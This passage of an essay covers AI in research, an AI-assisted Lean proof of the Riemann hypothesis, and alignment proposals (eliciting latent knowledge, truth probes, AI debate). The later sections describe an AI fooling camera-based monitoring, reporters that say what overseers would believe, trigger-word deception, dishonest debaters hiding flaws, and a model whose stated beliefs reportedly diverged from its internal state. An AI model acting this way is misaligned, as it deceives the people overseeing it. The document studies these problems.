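AI may also influence which questions scientists choose without ranking them. Nearly half the scientists in Codreanu's survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also reported broader research agendas. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that AI tools help individual scientists have more impact while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*). A scientist who makes every decision herself can therefore still choose the same question as her colleagues because their AI tools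 make it the easiest to pursue.

### Will human judgement stay decisive?

Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, thinks human judgement will become more valuable as answers become easier to get, and that the most valuable experts will be those who know which questions are worth asking. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, he imagines an AI proving that the square of a number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, then that the square of a number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on forever. Every proof would be correct, but none after the first would be worth having.

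His example is easy to filter out, though. Absolute Zero's reward would soon drop to zero on such exercises, and Graffiti's test could reject conjectures that add nothing. It is harder to recognise questions that look unpromising now but turn out to matter. Yates says that mathematicians have often recognised an idea's importance only decades later, so people aren't reliable judges of this either.

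Predicting which questions will produce useful results is a skill, and there is no obvious reason people should always be better at it than AI systems. Artiles and colleagues' coherence score already predicts many of the combinations researchers will try next, although predicting what people will do is easier than predicting what will prove important. If an AI's choices regularly led to better results than experts' choices, ignoring the AI's choices would be hard to justify.

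Codreanu told Gamble that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but that the hard part is deciding what to optimise. Suppose one experiment has a 90% chance of a discovery valued at 1 unit, and another has a 5% chance of a discovery valued at 30. The second has the higher expected value, 1.5 units against 0.9. But the discovery valued at 30 might be a treatment for a rare disease or an elegant theorem, and how much either is worth depends on what people want. An AI may estimate the chances better than anyone, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide what the discoveries are worth.

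There is a good case that people should decide which questions matter, but in practice they may not. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 hypotheses and shows a laboratory the 20 it ranks highest, from which the scientists choose ten. The scientists make the final decision, but they reject only ten hypotheses after the AI has rejected 980. If the AI's ranking favours safe projects, they can't correct that by thinking carefully about the 20 they see. They could check for this bias by also testing a few of the 980 at random, though each test would take laboratory time.

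This check becomes harder if the AI ranks hypotheses by a distinction that people lack. The scientists could understand all 20 hypotheses and still not know why the AI chose them. They could compare how often the AI's choices and the random ones succeeded, but only by a measure of success they already had. If the AI had chosen the 20 because they would help answer a further question that nobody could express, a good choice might look poor in the comparison.

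## What does a correct proof that nobody understands tell us?

Humans posed the Riemann hypothesis in exact terms in 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, understands all of it yet.

He published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, with a four-page note instead of a paper. The Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he wasn't yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". In the note, he also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that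 three days later he said the page count was a joke, but admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million, according to a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Bernhard Riemann studied how the primes thin out by using the zeta function,

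ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

When s is 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. The sum doesn't mention primes, but as Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains, Leonhard Euler found that it equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The factor for 2 equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and the factor for 3 equals 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …. Multiplying them gives one term for every number built from 2s and 3s. For example, 1/4ˢ times 1/3ˢ gives 1/12ˢ. Including the factors for all the other primes gives exactly one term for every whole number, because each whole number factors into primes in only one way.

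Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1 and a is the *real part*. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part ½.

The position of the zeros limits how far the primes can stray from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual estimate is too high by about 130. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is less than

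√x · ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. For a million, this limit is about 550. If there were a zero with real part 0.9, the error would sometimes grow roughly as fast as x to the power 0.9, instead of about as fast as its square root.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps.

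In Lean, every statement is a type of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose a file contains a function f proving that the square of any even number is even, and an object p proving that 6 is even. Lean will then accept f(6, p) as a proof that 36 is even. If q proves only that 8 is even, Lean will reject f(6, q), because f needs a proof that 6 is even here. Lean only checks that the types match, so the person running it doesn't have to know why even numbers have even squares.

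Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how Lean checks a proof. A large program translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a minimal language. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks the translation step by step. Mistakes by Claude or the large program do no harm as long as the kernel rejects them, so only the kernel has to be reliable.

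Kernels can have bugs too. Lean has had at least one that could have let a false statement through, and an AI trained to get its proofs accepted might learn to exploit such a bug. Mathematicians therefore checked Alpöge's proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all of them accepted it. Two of the kernels come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

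Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the check.

### What the check leaves to people

A proof assistant's kernel confirms that the code proves the statement in the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the one they had in mind.

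In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but is false. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number 3 or greater. Buzzard writes a version in Lean that begins "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, although Lean accepts it as a properly formed statement. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 would fix it.

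A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it impossible to prove. Suppose someone defined the zeta function only by its sum, and stated the Riemann hypothesis only for inputs where the sum converges. Those inputs all have a real part above 1, and the function is never zero there. "Every zero has real part ½" would then be true because there are no zeros. A student could prove it, and every proof checker's kernel would correctly accept the proof, but it would settle nothing about the primes.

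Alpöge's proof uses the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a library of mathematics that Lean users share. It says that every complex number s for which ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, except for s = 1 and numbers of the form −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number. Here it matters that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, because if they started at 1, the formula would fail to exclude −2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a function to return something for every input.

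*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument. Experts in number theory had also vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the whole claim is in two files and the other 175,185 only support it, so someone who wants to know what Alpöge proved can ignore nearly all the code.

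In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but someone who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so. One of the papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

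The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A slip in a definition will often make a theorem false, as in his version of Fermat's theorem, and the proof is good evidence against that kind of mistake. It is weaker evidence against a slip that makes the theorem easier to prove.

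The Riemann hypothesis is close to the best case for formal checking. Mathematicians have agreed on what it means for more than a century, and given Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, its formal statement fits on one line. Lean can't check answers to questions that people can't state formally, such as which housing policy is best.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers have discussed proofs of this kind since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to fewer than 2,000 arrangements of countries, which computers took over a thousand hours to check.

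Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can check every step. Nobody could do this for the proof of the four-colour theorem. Part of the reason for believing the theorem was that a computer had produced a certain result, which is the kind of evidence a laboratory experiment provides. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept a different idea of proof.

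Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. Simon publishes many ordinary proofs, then starts announcing results that he has verified himself but whose proofs are too long to include. His colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, though we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

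Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematicians had always relied on evidence of this sort, because anyone who uses a long calculation has to trust whoever did it. Human checking can also fail to settle whether a proof is correct. Twelve referees spent four years on Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and Xataka reports that they ended up 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a formal check of the proof, which was completed in 2014.

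If Alpöge had published only Claude's assurance that the hypothesis was true, Claude would have been in Simon's position. Lean makes it unnecessary to trust Claude, because mathematicians can survey Lean's kernel and run it themselves, even though they can't survey the 17 million lines it checks. In this respect the Riemann proof is better supported than the four-colour proof was in 1976.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also harder to understand at first than Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians could follow how Appel and Haken had reduced the problem, so they knew what the computer was checking and why its result would settle the question. On 20 November most of them knew only that a valid chain of steps led from Lean's axioms to the Riemann hypothesis.

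### Knowing that and understanding why

Knowing that the hypothesis is true is already useful. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the condition. Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis about a family of similar functions. In 1976 Gary Miller designed a test that could prove a number n prime if this generalised hypothesis held. Eric Bach later showed, on the same assumption, that running the test with every whole number up to 2(ln n)² is enough. For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 runs. A programmer can now rely on the test without reading Alpöge's proof, though tests that need no such assumption already existed.

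But almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of the University of Oxford told The New York Times, according to the Hindustan Times. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes a similar point in WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. If mathematicians understood the proof, they could build on it, and perhaps develop new areas of mathematics or find the next conjectures.

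The American mathematician William Thurston gave the classic defence of this view in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought Appel and Haken's proof made people uneasy because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that doubts about the theorem played little part. He saw advancing human understanding as the purpose of mathematics.

He had seen how proofs can fail to do that. Early in his career he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, others had largely abandoned the subject, though he believed plenty remained to discover. He partly blamed his own papers, which gave the results without enough of the thinking behind them. A proof that nobody understands could have the same effect, because it removes the most famous reason for working on a problem and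 gives newcomers no ideas to work with.

A published proof usually contains only part of what its author knows. The author has also learned which approaches fail and which steps matter most. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Lean checks the steps of a proof, but the code it checks doesn't include this knowledge.

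### Should Alpöge have released it?

Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have published the proof before he understood it. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called doing so "frankly completely outrageous." The Algorithmic Bridge collects other reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first.

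Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. In Calegari's version, Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf, but didn't claim to have written it in the usual sense.

Calegari has the better argument about access, because keeping the code private would have left the explanation to Alpöge and his colleagues. Granville's complaint is still reasonable, because others now have to do work that an author normally does, and they started without the author's knowledge of the problem.

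A second proof appeared on the same day, by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes it as a 900-page draft that mathematicians are still working through. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought it was credible and had no major gaps, but Masullo said it wasn't fit for submission. Masullo can explain his reasoning, but nobody has yet established that the draft is complete and correct. Alpöge's proof is therefore stronger evidence that the hypothesis is true, though Masullo's might teach people more about why it is true.

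### Can AI supply the explanation?

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact version has about 76,000 lines and a more readable one about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the compact version.

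Other people had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems never used, but according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, this could remove only about 8%. Sernau instead unpacked the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications that cut across the original files, and packed it up again. Some parts needed new arguments. More than 99% of the original lines were dispensable, so the size of the first version was a poor guide to how hard the ideas are.

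Lean makes this kind of rewriting safe, because its kernel can recheck the proof after every change. But for the same reason, nobody has to understand a proof to shorten it. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the new versions, and when they appeared no mathematician had read either in full.

Mathematicians have now worked out the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes, after subtracting their expected size, stay below x^(½ + 9ε) over long stretches of numbers, for ε as small as one likes. The second shows that a zero with real part above ½ would push the sums past this limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry known to Riemann. A zero with real part 0.4, for example, would imply another with real part 0.6, so ruling out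 zeros above ½ also rules them out below it.

The second and third parts use well-understood methods, but the first is difficult. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the first part's central ideas, drawing on a 15-step outline by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. The proof constructs mathematical objects that are divisible by very high powers and yet limited in size. In the simplest case of such a conflict, a whole number divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 in size must be 0. To get enough divisibility, the proof uses a chain of about √x *theta lifts*, a length Claude suggested. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. If x is a million, the chain has about a thousand of them.

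The written explanations are thinnest in this part. Rubinstein's 265-page working draft, which he wrote with three AI systems, reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. The short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. Two reconstructions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the argument step by step, but AI did much of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

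An English explanation also lacks the guarantee of correctness that the Lean code had. A reader who gets stuck on an AI-written page can't immediately tell whether she has missed something or the page is wrong, though she can look for the corresponding step in Lean. But the explanation doesn't have to match how Claude found the proof. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one misdescribed how it had added the numbers, but the arithmetic in it was correct. Likewise, an account of the Riemann proof can explain why the theorem is true even if Claude found it another way, though it may not show how Claude came to suggest a chain of that length.

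So far, little suggests that the proof depends on concepts people can't grasp. Lean requires an explicit definition of everything a proof uses, so this one can't contain a concept that nobody could state, though a definition could still be too long or strange for people to use. The outline draws on elliptic curves, theta functions and other established subjects. Tao had said in March that a solution would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. What people have extracted from the proof looks more like a new connection.

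An earlier AI proof became much simpler once people had studied it. In October, OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in a 49-page paper. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says the proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had not put together. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, Radziwiłł said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

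The Riemann proof hasn't reached that stage, but its method already seems to apply elsewhere. On 29 November Axiom announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. The code compiles, but it assumes three results from outside Lean, and people still have to confirm that it states them as published. Axiom's systems also write formal proofs, so the extension isn't good evidence that people understand the method. A mathematician using the method on a new problem without an AI's help would be better evidence.

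## Can an AI be made to report what people cannot check?

Lean could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had already stated the hypothesis in Lean. Nobody can state questions like "Is the diamond still in the vault?" or "Will this drug damage the liver?" in Lean. Even if an AI has information about the answer, asking it may not get a true answer. The AI may describe the world in terms that don't include diamonds or livers, or its training may have taught it to give whatever answer people would believe.

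### A goal whose terms disappear

An *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and relations in which a mind or model describes the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers define its goal in one ontology before it adopts a better one. Suppose its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and the programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything definite. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

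His solution is to translate the new states into the old ones. If U gives the value of each old state, and φ matches each new state with one or more old states, the agent can value a new state s by U(φ(s)). A computer searches for the φ that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about what actions do and what the agent will see.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program matched the ends of the five-square corridor with the ends of the four-square one, and its second and fourth squares with the old second and third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. Under this translation, only the right end has value, as most people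 would expect.

If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square, the same translation would have made the new second square worth 1 and the middle square worth about 0.5, although nobody had decided that the middle square was half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, poses the harder problem of specifying an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* gives the example of programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their AI's model, every carbon atom is an object of type 6, so the AI counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. When the AI discovers nuclear physics, its best model of the world no longer contains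 type-6 objects.

A person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, but according to the entry, no known formula would make an AI do the same. The result is worse if the programmers allow the AI to consider only worlds made of basic atoms. The simplest explanation for quantum experiments would then be that an enormous computer, itself made of basic atoms, is simulating them, and the AI would try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation.

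Even a sensible translation of the programmers' definition leaves open whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two extra neutrons, and the programmers had never heard of neutrons. The AI could ask them if it can still identify them, but it can't if it defined programmers as things made partly of type-6 objects.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know exactly but be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model. The second could arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because it might just find a more efficient way to represent the physics it already knows. Finding the counterpart of a human term in an AI's model is called *ontology identification*, and it is as necessary for asking the AI questions as for giving it goals. If Wentworth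 is right that many kinds of minds learn the same summaries of the world, "diamond" should have a counterpart in most models. But ontology identification can't help with a question that nobody can express, because it has to start from an existing human term.

### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get a model to report something it has worked out but doesn't show in its output. In their example, an AI guards a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the AI's plans are too complicated for them to follow.

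One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries it out. The AI then searches for a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that ends with a thief putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera produces just as good a video as one that keeps the thief out. People could install more cameras, but a sufficiently capable AI might find a way to fake what all of them show.

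To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must somehow take the picture into account, so it has information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as those where a weaker AI makes obvious attempts at tampering.

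Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond's location and reports it. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
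| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Hidden theft | Diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

People can label only the first two kinds of case, where the reporters agree, so training on those labels doesn't favour either one. More labels of the same kind wouldn't change this. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong. The translator will match 990 of the labels, but the simulator can match all 1,000 because it also predicts the mistakes.

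### Proposed fixes

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. One plausible situation is enough to reject the method, even if that situation is unlikely to arise. A rejected method might therefore still work most of the time.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, tamper with the camera and then label the case. If the operator used a software flaw that no observer would think of, a reporter that simulates the observers would get the case wrong. But another bad reporter could simulate an ideal observer, who checks for every flaw any human could think of. It would match all the operator's labels and fail only when the AI exploited something no human knew about, such as an undiscovered effect in transistors.

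AI assistants could then teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues reply that training may discover regularities more efficiently than any process that also explains them. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may be far easier to train than one that also produces explanations for each fold. People would keep learning but still not understand all the regularities the network uses.

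A different approach penalises reporters for using a lot of computation. This favours the translator over the simulator if looking up the diamond's location takes less computation than reconstructing a person's whole view of the situation. But if the predictor represents the room with ten trillion variables, finding the diamond among them could take more computation than simulating a person.

People could also reward reporters for relying on early stages of the predictor's calculation. The predicted video comes last, so a simulator that needs the video would be at a disadvantage. This approach can fail if a careful robber tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the robber controls the camera, the predictor's calculation already shows that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter could save time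 by answering "safe" as soon as it established that either the diamond would be safe or people would think so.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The translator's answers should vary more than the simulator's because only the translator distinguishes a real diamond from a picture of one. But a bad reporter could get the same reward by answering partly at random.

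Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to straightforward questions about the world, where a wrong answer is clearly wrong. An honest reporter would therefore help with questions whose answers people can't check, but not directly with questions they can't express. It could still protect people from some consequences of an AI using concepts they lack. If the diamond were gone and the AI had used an unknown transistor effect to fool the camera, people couldn't ask about the effect, but they could ask whether the diamond was in the room, and an honest reporter would tell them it wasn't.

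This assumes that the predictor's model has something corresponding to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry that the best model for prediction might not represent familiar objects at all. They imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts about society from principles that don't involve what any individual wants or believes. A translation into human concepts might still exist, but it could be much harder to find than a simulation of what people would say.

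### Reading answers from inside a model

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find what a language model represents as true without using any human labels, which would avoid teaching it to copy human mistakes. They gave the model each statement and its negation, and trained a probe to assign them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimised

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises uncertain answers, so a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

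Other properties also have this structure, though. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can achieve a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. Suppose some questions end with "banana" and the rest with "shed". A probe could label the statement true whenever the question ends with "banana" and label the negation true whenever it ends with "shed". It would be perfectly consistent and confident, whether or not its answers were correct. When the researchers added such words to real prompts, probes often learned to detect the words instead of the truth. When a prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, probes could learn to track her opinion, which is close to the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues feared.

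Alex Mallen and colleagues had more success in 2023 with a little supervision. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without Bob, where the models answered truthfully, and then used them on prompts with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two settings in how well true and false answers could be told apart, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

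This is encouraging evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving the wrong one, and that a probe can generalise from easy questions to harder ones. But the researchers knew all the answers, which let them calculate the 75%. They had also trained the models to switch between right and wrong answers at a signal. A model that had developed its own way of describing the world might be much harder to probe.

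It can be hard to say what a model "knows", as an incident in 2026 showed. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic had told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. It had weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

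Christiano and colleagues count a case as a clear failure only if the model knows its answer is wrong, so this case wouldn't qualify. In the vault example, it is easy to stipulate that the model knows. But if a probe detected doubt in Claude, it wouldn't show whether Claude had concluded that the internet was real or had only registered some evidence that it was.

### Debate between two AIs

People could have another model challenge what a model says, instead of reading its internal state. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two AIs answer a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each AI for winning. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that both AIs learn to be honest.

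Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob points out that an express service takes only two weeks. Each AI picks the objection most likely to defeat the other, so the debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the judge doesn't have to compare every fact about the two places.

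Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory problems require, to show how powerful this could be. Let H be a judge who can do only a modest amount of work, and q the question. With perfect play, Alice can win the debate for "yes" if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can make an opening statement (x₀) such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can respond with another statement (x₂), and so on, until the judge accepts her answer. A debate lets such a judge settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, whereas alone the judge could check only answers that come with a short proof. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomically long time.

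Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Bob asks her for the number in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, but hers must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

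*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to read very little of such a debate. Suppose that answering the question takes a circuit of about a million (2²⁰) simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge can settle the debate by reading 23 bits out of more than a million, 20 to find out which gate Bob means and three for its output and two inputs. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

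Both results assume that the debaters can solve any problem. Irving and colleagues describe their result as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to achieve all of PSPACE. The judge also has to understand the one step that decides the debate. This is easy when the step is a logic gate, but it may not be when the step is a claim about what a drug does in the liver.

In a first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. Later tests used questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues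 reported in 2024 that debates between language models raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%.

The judges in these experiments lacked information but had the concepts to understand it, so a debater could prove a point by quoting the relevant sentence from the story. The results are good evidence that debate can help with some questions that judges can't check themselves, but the experiments didn't test debate when the evidence itself involves unfamiliar concepts.

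### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and conclude that it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If she guesses a range, her opponent splits it in two and makes the same claim about each half. The prime-counting debate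 avoided this problem only because Bob had unlimited computing power and could always find the half with the wrong count.

A judge might dismiss this example, since the honest side can explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To make one, the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for the claim, assumes it and repeats the process. Because her answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims of this kind are all true is about 1 in 1,000. She has almost certainly assumed at least one false claim, but neither she nor her opponent knows which.

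Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano describe honest arguments that already had around 30 steps when the debaters had written out less than half of each argument. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. Even if each of 100 independent steps is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%.

The problem is worse when one side has concepts that the judge lacks. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can often give a short argument because it relies on her concepts, which she may trust from experience. For a layperson, she has to break the argument into simpler steps. The result may be so long, and so unlike her own thinking, that she can't reliably find mistakes in it herself. An AI with concepts that people lack would be in the expert's position whenever it debated in front of them.

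Debate could sometimes get around this by ending in an observation. A doctor in 1850 had no concept of a blood group, but an AI could have predicted whether two people's blood would clump when mixed, and he could have checked under a microscope without understanding why it mattered. He still could not have asked whether the blood was compatible unless he learned the concept, and two AIs competing to win would have no particular reason to teach him.

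### Putting probabilities on the steps

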